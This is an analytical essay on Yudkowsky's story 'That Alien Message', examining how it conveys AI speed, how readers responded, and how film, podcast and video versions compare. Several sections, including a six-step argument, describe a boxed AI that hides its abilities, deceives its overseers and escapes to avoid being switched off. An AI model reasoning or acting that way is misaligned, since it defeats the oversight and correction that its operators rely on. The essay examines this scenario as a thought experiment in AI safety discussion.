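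Intelligence and speed also help in different ways. A commenter imagined two reasoners who each receive one bit of data per day. One eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses each time, and the other eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the better reasoner needs about 30 days to get down to one, and the other needs about 72. (The commenter gave 20 and 49 days, but those are the figures for a million hypotheses.) The better reasoner gets more out of each bit. A faster thinker with the same methods has longer to work on each bit before the next one comes, which helps only if the extra work reveals more.

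Yudkowsky later removes the third advantage, a large population. Nearly the whole planet works on the first grids, and a large population helps because separate groups can search the positions of the stars, the timing of the changes and the pattern of bits in parallel. By the time the aliens explain how to reply, nine people are running the Earth. They add twenty Einsteins for one generation to read the aliens' physics papers, but otherwise the escape doesn't require many people. The number of active minds falls from billions to about a dozen or two, while the speed ratio stays the same.

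The humans' continuity is much harder to believe. Vinge expected a mind that was merely fast to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Yudkowsky's humans avoid this by dying or going into storage and letting fresh people take over. But each new crew has to inherit the plan and still want to carry it out, some eleven million times. Yudkowsky mentions "certain computer safeguards" that supervise the clones and says no more about them. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he puts the age of our species at about a hundred thousand years, so the plan has to last 5,000 times as long as humanity has existed.

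So speed is necessary to the plot, but it isn't sufficient. *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), another story from the same spring, expresses this doubt more directly. In it, a billionaire shows an AI researcher a processor far faster than anything she has seen. She tests it with programs that nobody can split into parallel parts, and confirms that it is one very fast machine, not many ordinary ones working together. Even so, she tells him that in AI research "there's nowhere that speed alone can take us". She says she is held back by a lack of insight, which more computing power won't supply.

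### More time, not a better mind

Yudkowsky keeps each of his humans near the human level, though he could have made them far more intelligent than any real person. An incident he describes in *My Childhood Role Model* shows a practical benefit of this choice. In his lectures he used to draw a scale of intelligence with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, a mouse and a chimpanzee to their left, and a long empty line to their right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said it looked wrong to him because Einstein should be far to the right. This left Yudkowsky speechless, because he thought the right-hand side belonged to things like a computer the size of Jupiter.

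If even Hofstadter thought of Einstein as near the top, many readers would have had no picture of a mind far above Einstein. Yudkowsky couldn't have supplied one either, because authors can't write down ideas that are beyond them. He admits in the same post that when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

Extra time is easier to write about than greater intelligence. Yudkowsky says that the humans' discoveries were "the stuff that occurred to me on first sitting down" with the problem, so he needed only to have an idea himself and give his characters ten years to find it. Readers can imagine having more time without having to imagine being cleverer than they are. Anyone who has spent a week on a puzzle and solved it on the last day knows what more time can do, and can imagine having a decade, good colleagues and nothing else to look at.

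The story can only give readers an idea of what ordinary thinking could achieve in a very long time. They have to take on trust that a better kind of mind would achieve more. Yudkowsky was mainly writing about that better kind of mind, but he couldn't show it, so he used speed partly as a substitute.

### The same events in the aliens' log

One way to test how much depends on the inversion is to tell the same events from the other side. If the aliens switched on the camera at nine in the morning, their laboratory log might look like this:

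> **Day 1, 09:00.** Camera on. Started with the sign for "rock".
>
> **Day 1, 09:09.** Explained how to signal back.
>
> **Day 1, 09:39.** It's slow, but friendly and curious about us. Gave it Internet access.
>
> **Day 1, 09:44.** It's reading a few physics papers.
>
> **Day 2.** Nothing to report.
>
> **Day 3.** Nothing to report.

The record has no entry for the fourth morning. Everything in the first half of the story, from the first flicker to the seventh grid, is over within four hundredths of a second of nine o'clock. The record leaves out the theories, the students who test them, the correction after the third grid and the nine clones. It also leaves out the deception, because "slow, but friendly" is what the humans wanted the aliens to think.

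The aliens also look much better in the log. They work quickly, write things down, and try to teach before they ask for anything. Giving a stranger Internet access after 39 minutes is careless, but it isn't obviously foolish. A reader with only the log could see the danger by multiplying every interval by 61 billion and imagining what somebody might do in that much time. Vinge and Bostrom had asked their readers to do much the same.

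A story told from the slow side can have more in it than this. In Egan's *Crystal Nights*, which came out a month before Yudkowsky's story, a billionaire and his staff breed crab-like creatures in a simulated world that end up thinking "millions of times faster than their creators". Egan shows the speed by making the overseers late for everything. Three hours after a briefing in which nothing was wrong, an assistant reports that he is losing track of the creatures' language. At a ratio of one million, those three hours are more than 340 years for the creatures. When they are about to land on their moon, the billionaire hurries to the basement, although he knows the landing will be "ancient history" before he can watch a recording of it.

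These scenes convey speed well, and they are frightening in a way the log isn't, because Egan's overseers know they are falling behind. But Egan shows little of the creatures' thinking, and he covers their Galileo and their Newton in a single sentence. To have a creature and its maker hold a real conversation, he has to slow the whole simulation to a human pace. Yudkowsky's aliens also own the computer and could presumably slow or stop it, but nothing in their log gives them a reason to.

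## What did readers take from the story?

Readers began replying to *That Alien Message* the day Yudkowsky posted it and were still replying after the film version came out in September 2024. The thread has 176 comments. Nobody asked these readers set questions, so their comments show what they noticed for themselves. But they all chose to comment, and readers who found the story boring may not have.

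### How soon readers noticed

A commenter called Eric spent the first half of the story wondering what the lesson was. The ending completely surprised Eric, who thought Yudkowsky's earlier posts should have given it away. Ben Jones, who commented on the day the story appeared, admitted to the same trouble "until about half way". Yudkowsky interrupts the story at roughly that point to explain his moral and mentions a superintelligence hooked up to a webcam, so Jones may have understood the lesson from the explanation rather than the plot.

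Another reader, much later in the thread, realized that the story was about AI only in the third-to-last paragraph, where the humans solve protein folding and get an alien to mix the vials. By then the reader had read past the plan to get out of the box and the campaign for Internet access, and so had followed almost the whole deception from the deceivers' side. A viewer who came to the text after seeing the film already knew the plot, and found its Earth "a slight bit on the mean side" by comparison.

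One reader had nightmares about the last part of the story and only later realized where they came from. The same reader concluded that a very intelligent AI might think it safer to subjugate or eliminate its "hosts" than to cooperate and leave them able to switch it off.

Some of the warmest praise came from people who already agreed with Yudkowsky. A commenter called RI was "already with you on AI-boxing" and said the story clarified it. Jones had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing on making AI safe and had "never seen anything as convincing as the last two posts". The other post was *Einstein's Speed*, an essay that made its argument before the story appeared, so it's unclear how much of his praise was for the story.

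A reader, jvz, valued the story after talking to a friend who had asked why people couldn't simply keep an AI inside a computer. When somebody warned jvz against taking beliefs from fiction, jvz replied, "It was my beliefs that made me appreciate this story." That may be true of many of its admirers. Their comments are good evidence that the story can sharpen an idea for people who already hold it, but weak evidence that it can persuade newcomers. Nobody has tested that by giving the story to one group of newcomers and a plain argument, such as Vinge's locked home, to another.

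### Where the story lost people

Dirkjan Ochtman stopped paying attention at the story's first sentence, which describes a world with an average IQ of 140, because the average IQ is 100 by definition. Another reader pointed out that the sentence says "on our scale", but allowed that Yudkowsky might have added those words after seeing the complaint.

A newcomer asked whether the Earth people were collectively the AI, and a later commenter confirmed that they were, calling the story a parable about AI safety research. Another reader complained that the story allowed several interpretations, wished the author would explain it, and guessed that the moral was that Yudkowsky was afraid of AI.

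A reader called dsj gave up about three quarters of the way through, then saw Eric's comment about the surprise, went back, and liked the twist. By word count, that point is close to the end of the essay, just before the lesson on "rock". Another commenter had worried about the same spot and wanted the moral moved to the end, because people would think the story was over and leave with the impression of "a crummy incomplete story". A reply said that more was obviously coming and that people who stop halfway through a post wouldn't care about a notice telling them so, but dsj did go back after reading about a surprise.

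Readers who stop at the essay miss nearly everything the story conveys about speed. They have seen the humans wait ten years between frames, but they haven't met the aliens or learned that each wait lasted a few milliseconds for the aliens.

One commenter, bambi, understood the story well but wasn't persuaded, and offered three possible lessons with heavy sarcasm. One was that a perfect rationalist ends up with paranoid delusions. Another was that people should breed themselves for intelligence in case they get a chance to crush their creators. The third, which bambi thought most likely and which fairly describes the plot, was that it would be dangerous to build an AI as smart as billions of clever people, run it a hundred trillion times faster than us in a vast virtual universe, and pay no attention to what it was doing. Bambi concluded, "So, um, let's not then."

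Here the size of the numbers worked against the story, because it made the dangerous machine sound like something nobody would ever build. A later reply correctly pointed out that the danger of an extreme machine doesn't make a more modest one safe. But the story shows only the extreme machine, so readers have to scale it down themselves, and bambi chose to dismiss it instead.

### What they argued about

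These are rough counts of the comments by main subject. Many comments touch on more than one subject, and someone else would put some of them in different rows.

| Main subject | Comments |
|---|---|
| How much a mind can learn from little data | 40 |
| Consciousness, and how people should treat an AI | 30 |
| The story itself, what it means and whether it works | 30 |
| Confinement, manipulation and whether an AI would turn on its makers | 25 |
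| IQ scores | 20 |
| How much computing power the humans' feats would take | 10 |
| The difference in thinking speed | 2 |
| Jokes, corrections and everything else | 20 |

These are counts of comments, not readers. One person, pnrjulius, wrote 18 of the comments, about a tenth of the thread, apparently roughly four years after the story came out. Half of those 18 were about consciousness and morality.

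Most of the largest group discussed the stated moral, asking, for instance, what an AI could work out from a video of a falling rock. One commenter listed the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the colours we see, and said this had taken "a mere human brain" five minutes. Others replied that each of these deductions relied on knowledge the AI wouldn't have.

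The discussion of consciousness began when RI asked whether it would be right to make minds like the story's humans serve their makers' wishes. Yudkowsky answered that it would be immoral, and that a safe AI shouldn't be a person at all. The argument that followed had little to do with the plot. Even the IQ figure in the story's first sentence drew about ten times as many comments as the difference in speed.

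The LessWrong community's summary of the story also leaves out speed. It comes from the site's wiki and accompanied a May 2012 repost of the story for discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*. Like Yudkowsky's guide to the series, the summary describes what a large team could deduce from a frame or two. Its example is Galilean gravity, the rule that falling things accelerate at a constant rate, which is a more modest deduction than general relativity. A description of the film version of *That Alien Message* mentions a "slow trickle of bits", but this refers to the speed of the signal rather than of the minds.

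### The few who mentioned speed

About eleven comments (six percent) mention the difference in thinking speed or in how much time passes on each side. Several mention it only in passing, including Jones's "smart/quick" reply to the newcomer and bambi's joke.

The speed difference came up when commenters argued about whether the humans should have cooperated with the aliens. A commenter called Unknown thought that people in the humans' position would be happy to. If an AI he had programmed wanted a body, he wrote, he saw no reason not to help it get one. Another commenter, iwdw, asked how long that would take in the story if the aliens needed a little less than a year of their own time to build the technology. "So only another 150 billion years for us to wait?" iwdw wrote, and that would be just to start testing.

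The figure is too high. At the story's ratio, one alien year is about 61 billion years for the humans, so 150 billion would be about two and a half alien years. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact number. A year's wait for a body sounds generous to the people building it, but hopeless to a mind that must wait tens of billions of years. The difference in speed gives the fast mind a reason to act without its makers' knowledge even if both sides mean well, and iwdw found that reason by imagining being one of the humans.

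Two other readers also considered speed from the fast minds' point of view. RI, asking about morality, weighed half a billion years of thinking minds against three days of "primitive rock fans". Replying to iwdw years later, pnrjulius asked who would want to become a tentacled being that thinks a billion times slower. Because the story made humans the fast minds, all three readers could imagine serving, waiting for or turning into something very slow, which a table of speed ratios would not have let them do.

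In the remaining comments, readers resisted the idea of speed or played it down. One argued that Einstein's mind, copied into a very fast computer and shown one frame a decade, would "just go mad and die". Another asked how fast an AI could learn anything if its experiments took time to run. The reader who had nightmares took comfort in thinking that the gap in intelligence and time scale would probably open gradually. Another called the gap in the story "completely unrealistic" but still recommended the story to people who assume a machine must think at a human pace.

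No commenter reports having thought differently about speed before reading the story. Part of the reason may be that people comment on what they dispute. People can dispute Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam, but anyone who owns a computer already believes that computers are fast. He also told readers that the moral was about evidence. So the shortage of comments on speed doesn't prove that readers missed the point, but the main evidence that the story taught its first readers about speed is the comments by iwdw and two or three others.

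### Later recommendations

The story has lasted much better than most blog posts of its age. By 2025 LessWrong's readers had given it 407 points, more than three times the score of any other post from May 2008. More than 200 later posts and comments link to it, the latest from May 2026. They include ten of the site's welcome threads for newcomers, from December 2011 to January 2017, and the opening part of an advanced introduction to AI alignment from December 2025. Many people therefore came to the story as recommended reading on a site where its author was the best-known writer, so their good opinion of it is less surprising.

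Judging by their titles, which are only a rough guide, about a dozen of the discussions that link to the story are about keeping an AI confined, several more are about learning from limited data, and only three are clearly about thinking speed. One of those three is a 2014 discussion called "Speed superintelligence?", where a commenter linked to the story. Another commenter linked to it in 2022 under a post that proposed slow-motion videos as intuition pumps, which are thought experiments meant to make a conclusion feel natural without proving it.

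The third discussion began in March 2023, when a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, asked for good depictions of the speed mismatch between advanced AI and humans. The user wanted something more realistic than superheroes who run so fast that everyone else seems frozen. One person suggested Yudkowsky's story and called it memorable, but warned that it was only a partial analogy and not the realistic depiction the user wanted.

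At least one reader thought of the story in connection with speed 15 years after it appeared. A discussion on the same forum two months earlier also links to the story. It was about which films or books about an AI takeover would frighten somebody into taking AI seriously.

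## What happens when the same point is made in other ways?

Yudkowsky and others have since made the story's point in a film, in conversation, with a video clip and in single sentences. Each version changes or drops some part of the original, which gives a rough idea of what that part contributed, though nobody has compared the versions in an experiment.

Yudkowsky casts humans as the AI and puts the reader on their side, but a writer can do one without the other. A story can cast humans as the AI and keep the reader on the overseers' side, or it can show the world from a fast mind's point of view while humans play themselves.

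### The film

The 2024 animated film stays closest to the original. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, produced it from Frost's script, which keeps the flickering stars, the grids, the tentacles and the lesson on "rock". The script leaves out the essay in the middle, including the webcam and the falling apple, and the narrator never mentions AI. A LessWrong commenter wrote, "I assume this is meant to illustrate AI risk. If so, yes, I'm terrified." So at least one viewer made the connection without help, though on a site where people often discuss AI.

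Cutting the essay removes the point where at least one reader gave up on the story. Frost gives the essay's main argument to the old people of the other Earth, whose children ask how anyone could get a universe's physics out of four pictures. The old people answer that the four grids held about sixteen million bits, and that each bit "can at most halve your uncertainty". The claim about each bit is true only on average, but the argument now takes a few sentences and doesn't interrupt the plot. Frost also replaces the average IQ of 140, which started many arguments under the original, with people who are just "a fair bit smarter" than we are.

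In the original, readers drift onto the humans' side as the pronoun changes. Frost makes the shift explicit. After forty years of grids, the narrator says, "Let's put ourselves in their shoes," and from then on calls the humans "we". The explicit invitation is less graceful, but it comes before the viewer has met the aliens, so it doesn't give away who they are.

The film also gives a fuller sense of how long those forty years are. Yudkowsky covers the later grids in a few words, while Frost mentions that the bright students who puzzled over the first grid are now elderly teachers, and that some adults can't remember a world without grids. A viewer who might not think much about "ten years" can see that a career has gone by in five frames.

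A bigger change is that the film reveals the aliens' pace earlier. Yudkowsky holds this back until his last few paragraphs. In the film, the narrator says soon after the "rock" lesson that the humans live through ten years while the aliens record a single frame. Viewers can therefore understand why the humans have time to plan their escape so carefully while the planning is still under way, but they lose most of the shock of learning at the end that the aliens had only a few days.

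Frost also changed the numbers. The humans work for a million years before they are ready to act, and in that time the aliens send them 167 minutes of video. At one frame per decade, a million years is 100,000 frames. Over 167 minutes, or 10,020 seconds, that is about ten frames per second, so each second for the aliens is about a century for the humans.

| | The 2008 story | The film |
|---|---|---|
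| Speed ratio | about 61 billion | about 3 billion |
| One alien second | 1,900 years | 100 years |
| The aliens' camera | 190 frames per second | 10 frames per second |
| The humans learn to signal back | after about a million years (9 alien minutes) | after about 3,000 years (30 alien seconds) |
| The whole escape | 500 million years (3 alien days) | about 27 million years (a little over 3 alien days) |

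A century per second is much easier to remember than 1,900 years, and viewers could use it to convert any other time in the film. But the script doesn't keep to it. After the million years, the humans wait three more alien days for the proteins they need, which the narrator calls "lifetimes in ours". At a century per second, three days is about 26 million years, so nearly all of the humans' time in the film passes in one sentence near the end. If "lifetimes" means about four centuries, the speed ratio has dropped from 3 billion to about 50,000. Most likely, the three days were left over from the original when the other figures changed.

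In the film, the humans read the aliens' internet through one flickering star, at one bit per second. The narrator presents this as a severe limit that leaves them years to decide what to read first. For the aliens, the same star carries about three billion bits per second, faster than most home internet connections. These numbers make it clearer that overseers who wanted a boxed mind's channel to be narrow for the mind inside would have to make it absurdly narrow by their own standards.

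Few people commented on the film on LessWrong, and those who did said little about speed. One wanted more digits of the 1.005 seconds between flickers, to try to work out how many fingers the aliens have. The long wait did come up, but as a problem with the plot that needed explaining. Another commenter asked what freezing most of humanity added to the metaphor, and somebody replied that it was there to make the world coherent, since a civilization that waits millions of years has to stay much the same throughout.

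### Other stories

Alicorn, a writer of online fiction, published "Starwink" in August 2019. It is a commissioned retelling of Yudkowsky's story, about 8,800 words long, and is also told from the fast minds' perspective. Because it keeps this inversion, it can't show how the point would come across without it. One reader recommended reading it with Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights", as a similar story from the other perspective.

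Egan gets the reader to sympathize with his crab-like creatures even though the story follows their maker. The maker breeds them by selection, so a great many die to produce a few clever ones, and the reader can object to that without imagining being a crab. The creatures eventually escape into a universe they have made. Egan's story suggests that a writer can make readers care about minds in a box without casting humans as those minds. But his readers don't experience the speed difference as the fast minds would, spending ten years on a problem while the people outside draw a breath.

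### Asking one person to play the part

Yudkowsky tried a spoken version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023, during a discussion of how an advanced AI might kill people. He asked Fridman to imagine being inside a box connected to an alien civilization's internet, thinking very fast while the aliens moved very slowly, and to say what he would do.

Fridman therefore played the same role as the humans in the story, but he also had to make up the plot on the spot, in front of a large audience. Readers of "That Alien Message" only have to follow a plan that Yudkowsky has already worked out, in which each step gives the humans a reason for the next. Fridman had to decide whether he wanted to leave the box, how he would do it and what he would do afterwards, and he kept changing the subject while Yudkowsky kept bringing him back.

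Motive was part of the trouble. Fridman had no universe to save, as the humans in the story do, so Yudkowsky suggested that he might object to how the aliens ran their world, as some people object to factory farming. A listener later asked why a mind in a box would be impatient if it was made of code and had no particular lifespan. The question hardly comes up in the story, because people there grow old and die between lessons.

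Yudkowsky eventually explained that he wanted to convey what it means to be in conflict with something smarter than you, and that he was using speed as a metaphor for intelligence because some people find the direct version hard to grasp. Fridman said he understood, but found it easier to think about real systems, such as recommendation algorithms that manipulate people without their noticing. He said he could picture that without putting himself in the AI's position. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could understand the full depth of the problem without thinking about something actually smarter than they were.

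This is one of Yudkowsky's clearest explanations of why he uses speed. It also supports the suspicion that in the original he used speed partly as a substitute for a better kind of mind. But Fridman's reply is reasonable, because he had been asked to do something difficult and already had a picture of AI that seemed adequate to him.

Listeners on LessWrong mostly blamed the format. One found the exchange painful and thought Fridman should have had a few options to choose from. Another suspected that Yudkowsky had bored Fridman, and thought a speaker should notice this and drop the example. But the example worked for one listener, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about how alien an AI would be. This listener found it much easier to imagine a fast human among slow aliens than something several times smarter than the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann, and said the latter "makes my brain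 shut off".

The same listener suggested replacing the aliens with ordinary humans. The listener thought a sped-up von Neumann surrounded by slow people would still see them as his own kind and wouldn't try to kill them, even if he disapproved of how they lived. This change keeps the speed ratio the same but removes much of the menace. The aliens in Yudkowsky's version therefore make it easier for the fast mind to treat its overseers as an obstacle.

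Later in the interview, Yudkowsky used aliens again, imagining that he went to a distant galaxy full of aliens much stupider than he was and learned to predict what they would say. His point was that a system trained to predict human writing doesn't have to be human inside, just as he wouldn't turn into one of the aliens by learning to imitate them. The example still relies on putting a human in the AI's place, but it works without a box, an escape or a difference in speed.

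### Looking at people who barely move

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has a reason for avoiding stories altogether. In about twelve years of explaining the dangers of AI, he found that people often asked for one story of how things could go wrong. When he gave them a plausible one, they thought of a way to prevent that disaster and felt safe again, so they needed another story, and then another. In 2022 he recommended starting with something more general.

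Critch begins with the ten-million-fold speed gap between transistors and brain cells. He then shows people a slow-motion video by the artist Adam Magyar, shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform barely move. After about thirty seconds, he asks the viewers to imagine a year in which AI makes decisions all over the world at ten million times our speed, and humans seem like plants or rocks to it.

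The video shows viewers what a fast mind would see, but the slow creatures on the platform are obviously us, so nobody has to work out who stands for whom. It also takes half a minute and doesn't depend on a plot that somebody could try to prevent.

Critch said he had compared humans facing AI to plants facing humans in conversations with about thirty people, and all of them seemed more thoughtful afterward. He also showed the video to roughly half of them, and they seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong.

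This is the only comparison between two versions of the point, and it is very weak evidence. Critch judged the reactions himself, knew who had seen the video, and hoped it would help. He didn't say how he decided whom to show it to. The groups were also small. Suppose ten of fifteen people who saw the video had come up with their own ideas, compared with five of fifteen who didn't see it. Even if the video made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven. Critch also gave nobody a story to read, so we can't tell from his trial whether the video works better or worse than "That Alien Message".

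A simpler explanation for his result is that looking at a nearly still picture for thirty seconds gives people thirty seconds to think. The pause may have helped more than the picture, and showing a blank screen for the same length of time would test this. If the pause did help more, that would still illustrate Critch's point in a small way, because the viewer gets some thinking done while the people on the platform barely move.

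Critch described the footage as slowed about a hundred times. One commenter doubted this, because Magyar had filmed at 1,300 frames per second and the video seemed to play at 50, which would make it 26 times slower than life. The video lasts about two minutes, so if it were slowed a hundred times, it would show only 1.2 seconds of real time, too short for the train to stop. At 26 times, it would show 4.6 seconds, so the commenter is probably right.

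Either figure is tiny compared with ten million. At that ratio, the same 4.6 seconds would take about a year and a half to watch, and in thirty seconds a viewer would see three millionths of a second of the real world, which would look the same as a still photograph. One person suggested a similar video in which a girl runs along the platform, because her movement lets viewers tell that they're watching slow motion. But a video can only convey the lower speed ratios, and for higher ones Critch has to ask people to use their imagination, as Vinge and Bostrom did.

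Yudkowsky has also used a train video. In a later interview with Chris Williamson for the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, he put the ratio at about a thousand to one and compared a person seen at that pace to a slow-moving statue. Somebody walking normally would cover about 1.4 millimetres in each second of such a mind's time. A LessWrong user, foyle, thought in *foyle's shortform* that this was the best Yudkowsky had ever explained the dangers, with sharper analogies than before, and credited Williamson with keeping the conversation on track. That praise was for the whole interview, so it is weak evidence about the video.

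Speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as they can, are another way to show a difference in speed. Someone suggested them in *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, the 2023 forum discussion in which another person recommended Yudkowsky's story, and gave a speedrun of *Ultimate Doom* as an example. Watching one gives a sense of how much better the best play can be than normal play. But a good speedrun usually depends on many hours of practice that viewers never see, so they have to imagine that practice to understand the player's advantage. The alien overseers would likewise have to imagine the work humans did during what seemed to the aliens like three uneventful days.

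### In a sentence or two

The shortest versions give a ratio and convert it into years. One contributor to *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* liked to say that if AI runs at ten million times human speed, one year of human history equals ten million years of AI experience. This is easy to repeat and includes the calculation that Yudkowsky left to his readers. But like the earlier arguments, it is weak because it doesn't describe anything the AI does in those ten million years.

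Another contributor offered a more cautious version. Chips are ten million times faster than the brain, but the brain is very good at doing many things at once. Even if our programs were 100,000 times worse at that, AI would still be a hundred times faster than us, and one week outside would give it almost two years. This is less astonishing than ten million years, but most people can picture what a colleague might get done in two years, and bambi would have found it harder to mock.

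Yudkowsky wrote his own short version for *TIME* magazine in the same week as the Fridman interview. He told readers to picture an entire alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than humans, starts out confined to computers, and is surrounded by creatures that seem to it "very stupid and very slow". He told them not to picture a bookish thinker who lives on the internet and sends nasty emails, an image that closely resembles the "ghost in a box" he had complained about in 2008.

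The sentence keeps most of the story's elements, including the civilization, the confinement and the dull overseers. But it returns to the usual roles, with the aliens as the AI and the humans as themselves. Readers briefly see their own slowness from outside, then go back to being the ones under threat. They have no reason to wonder what they would do in the aliens' place, as iwdw did after reading the story. On the other hand, the sentence leaves no doubt about who is supposed to be the AI.

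Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also uses people to represent AI, much as "That Alien Message" does, but he puts the reader among the slower minds. In a 2024 essay on the benefits of powerful AI, he described it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. In a 2026 essay, he imagined fifty million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world and taking ten mental steps for every one of ours. He asked the reader to be the national security adviser of another country, who has to decide how worried to be.

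The phrase is also mainly about numbers and ability, more than speed. The difference matters for serial thinking. In the earlier example of a thousand-year problem that is one tenth serial, fifty million people working ten times faster than us would finish the part they could share almost at once, but the serial part would still take them ten years. A single mind with a speed ratio of one million would finish the whole problem in under nine hours.

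A ten-to-one speed difference is also small enough for ordinary diplomacy. If the adviser took a day to answer a message, the geniuses would wait ten days, which is annoying but far shorter than the thousands of years that Yudkowsky's humans spend on one gesture. An adviser can imagine negotiating with such a country, spying on it or asking it for help. The speed difference in Yudkowsky's story is about six billion times larger, so the aliens have lost before they finish deciding what to say.

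## Can a story convey something that an argument cannot?

You can tell somebody in a few seconds that an AI might think a million times faster than they do, but "That Alien Message" takes about ten minutes to read. If both give the same reasons for the same conclusion, the story is just a slower, more enjoyable way to make the argument. Philosophers have debated a very similar question about thought experiments, which physicists since Galileo have used to defend their theories.

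John Norton's *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument "disguised in a vivid pictorial or narrative form". Norton reasons that we learn about the world by observing it, and imagining a scene gives us no new observations. Anything we learn from a thought experiment must therefore come from reasoning about what we already knew. One case Norton discusses is Einstein's, in which a physicist is trapped in a box in remote space while someone outside accelerates it. Einstein used it to argue that the physicist couldn't tell the acceleration from gravity. Norton thinks we can always rewrite any thought experiment as an argument, with its unspoken assumptions added, and get the same result.

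He also discusses pairs of thought experiments with contradictory results, at least one of which must be wrong. It's easy to write an opposite for Yudkowsky's, in which the aliens run their simulated universe for a hundredth of a second, stop it, and spend a month reading the records. The humans get about nineteen years before the first stop, when the aliens discover physicists all over the planet arguing about them. That could also make a good story, and in it nobody escapes. To choose between the two stories, we have to ask whether real overseers would stop to look and whether they would understand what they found, rather than which story is more vivid.

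Tamar Gendler defended a larger role for imagination in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998). To attack the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster, Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On that view, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Gendler argues that reasoning about these imagined stones can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not.

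An Aristotelian who reads only the abstract argument can look for a loophole, perhaps by saying that two tied stones are neither one body nor two. This is harder to believe while picturing the stones, because everyone knows from experience that a bit of string makes little difference. The Aristotelian already knew this but hadn't connected it with the theory. Gendler's view in this dispute is that imagining a case can reorganize what somebody believes without adding new facts.

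### The argument inside the story

Rewritten in Norton's way, "That Alien Message" comes to something like this:

1. A boxed mind could think far faster than its overseers.
2. With that much extra time, it could learn far more than they would expect from the little data they gave it.
3. It could also learn how they think, and plan what to tell them.
4. Because they could switch it off, it would have a reason to hide its abilities and get out.
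5. Its messages would reach somebody it could persuade or deceive into acting for it.
6. So it could escape before its overseers noticed that anything was wrong.

Yudkowsky sets the speed ratio in the story without giving any support for step 1, so anyone who doubts that step has to go back to the argument about neurons and transistors. But reducing the other steps to a list loses a good deal of what the story conveys.

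Most people have never thought about step 2 as a general claim and may not know what to make of it. The story lets them try it on a specific case. When the bits begin to repeat after five hours, a reader may guess before the characters do that they form a picture, and may then wonder what else someone could find in ten years. Readers already knew that scientists make progress between experiments, but they may not have applied that knowledge to a computer with a webcam.

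The difference is larger for step 4. Readers who meet it as a bare claim are likely to ask why a program would want anything. By the time the story reaches this step, its readers are already on the humans' side and would keep quiet too.

Norton could reply that these are the unspoken assumptions he meant, and that we should add them to the list. He seems to be right if we are deciding whether to believe the conclusion. Galileo's stones expose a contradiction, which somebody can find by thinking. Yudkowsky's conclusion is a prediction about machines and the people who watch them, and it could be false even if every reader finds the story natural. Readers who accept step 4 because they would be afraid of dying have learned something about themselves, but they still need a reason to think an AI would be similar.

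But somebody has to imagine the case before they can write the longer list, and a reader given the short one probably won't fill in the rest. Gendler's point therefore explains why the story can convey more than the argument, even if it can't prove more.

The list of six steps doesn't settle much by itself either. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) raises this objection to Norton's view that a thought experiment is good when its underlying logical form has certain desirable properties. It argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. The six steps follow from one another fairly well, but so could the steps of an argument for an implausible conclusion, such as an alien invasion next Tuesday.

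### Turning the knobs

Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 while criticizing a thought experiment by John Searle that also puts a human in a machine's place. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. People outside would think a Chinese speaker had written the answers, although he understood neither the questions nor the answers. He concluded that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything.

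Searle and Yudkowsky both place the reader inside the machine, but they produce opposite feelings. Searle's reader finds nobody there who understands, while Yudkowsky's finds a whole civilization. Speed partly explains the difference. A person carrying out one step per second would need almost 32 years to do what a processor running at a billion steps per second does in one second. Neither author asks the reader to consider a speed between Searle's extremely slow human and Yudkowsky's extremely fast ones.

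Dennett came to think that intuition pumps could be useful as well as misleading. To tell whether one is misleading, he recommended "turning the knobs", a phrase he credited to Hofstadter, which means changing one detail at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still feels natural. In Yudkowsky's story, the obvious detail to change is the speed ratio. The table below keeps the aliens, their camera and their three days the same, and changes only how fast the humans think.

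| Speed ratio | Wait between frames | Time to prepare a reply while an alien talks for five seconds | Three alien days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 seconds | 50 seconds | 30 days |
| 10,000 | 52 seconds | 14 hours | 82 years |
| 1,000,000 | 86 minutes | 58 days | 8,200 years |
| 61 billion | 10 years | 9,700 years | 500 million years |

At a speed ratio of 10,000, the deception still feels possible. A committee could spend fourteen hours on every answer, and the whole affair would take 82 years, a long human lifetime. But the physics would feel different, because a new frame would arrive every minute, leaving no time to build and test theories between frames. Readers would credit the humans' success to the amount of data. The humans might well succeed anyway, with that long to study the recording.

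If the humans thought only ten times faster than the aliens, most of the menace would be gone. They would have less than a minute to think while an alien finished a sentence, and a month to carry out the whole plan. So the feeling that the overseers never had a chance depends heavily on a number that Yudkowsky picked, and the story doesn't help readers choose a more realistic one.

### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

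Yudkowsky himself had warned people not to learn about AI from stories. He coined the phrase for this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and explained it in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

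One of Yudkowsky's complaints is that storytellers can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one. To show how silly a story would look if it spread probability the same way, he describes a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. Stories also have to entertain. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

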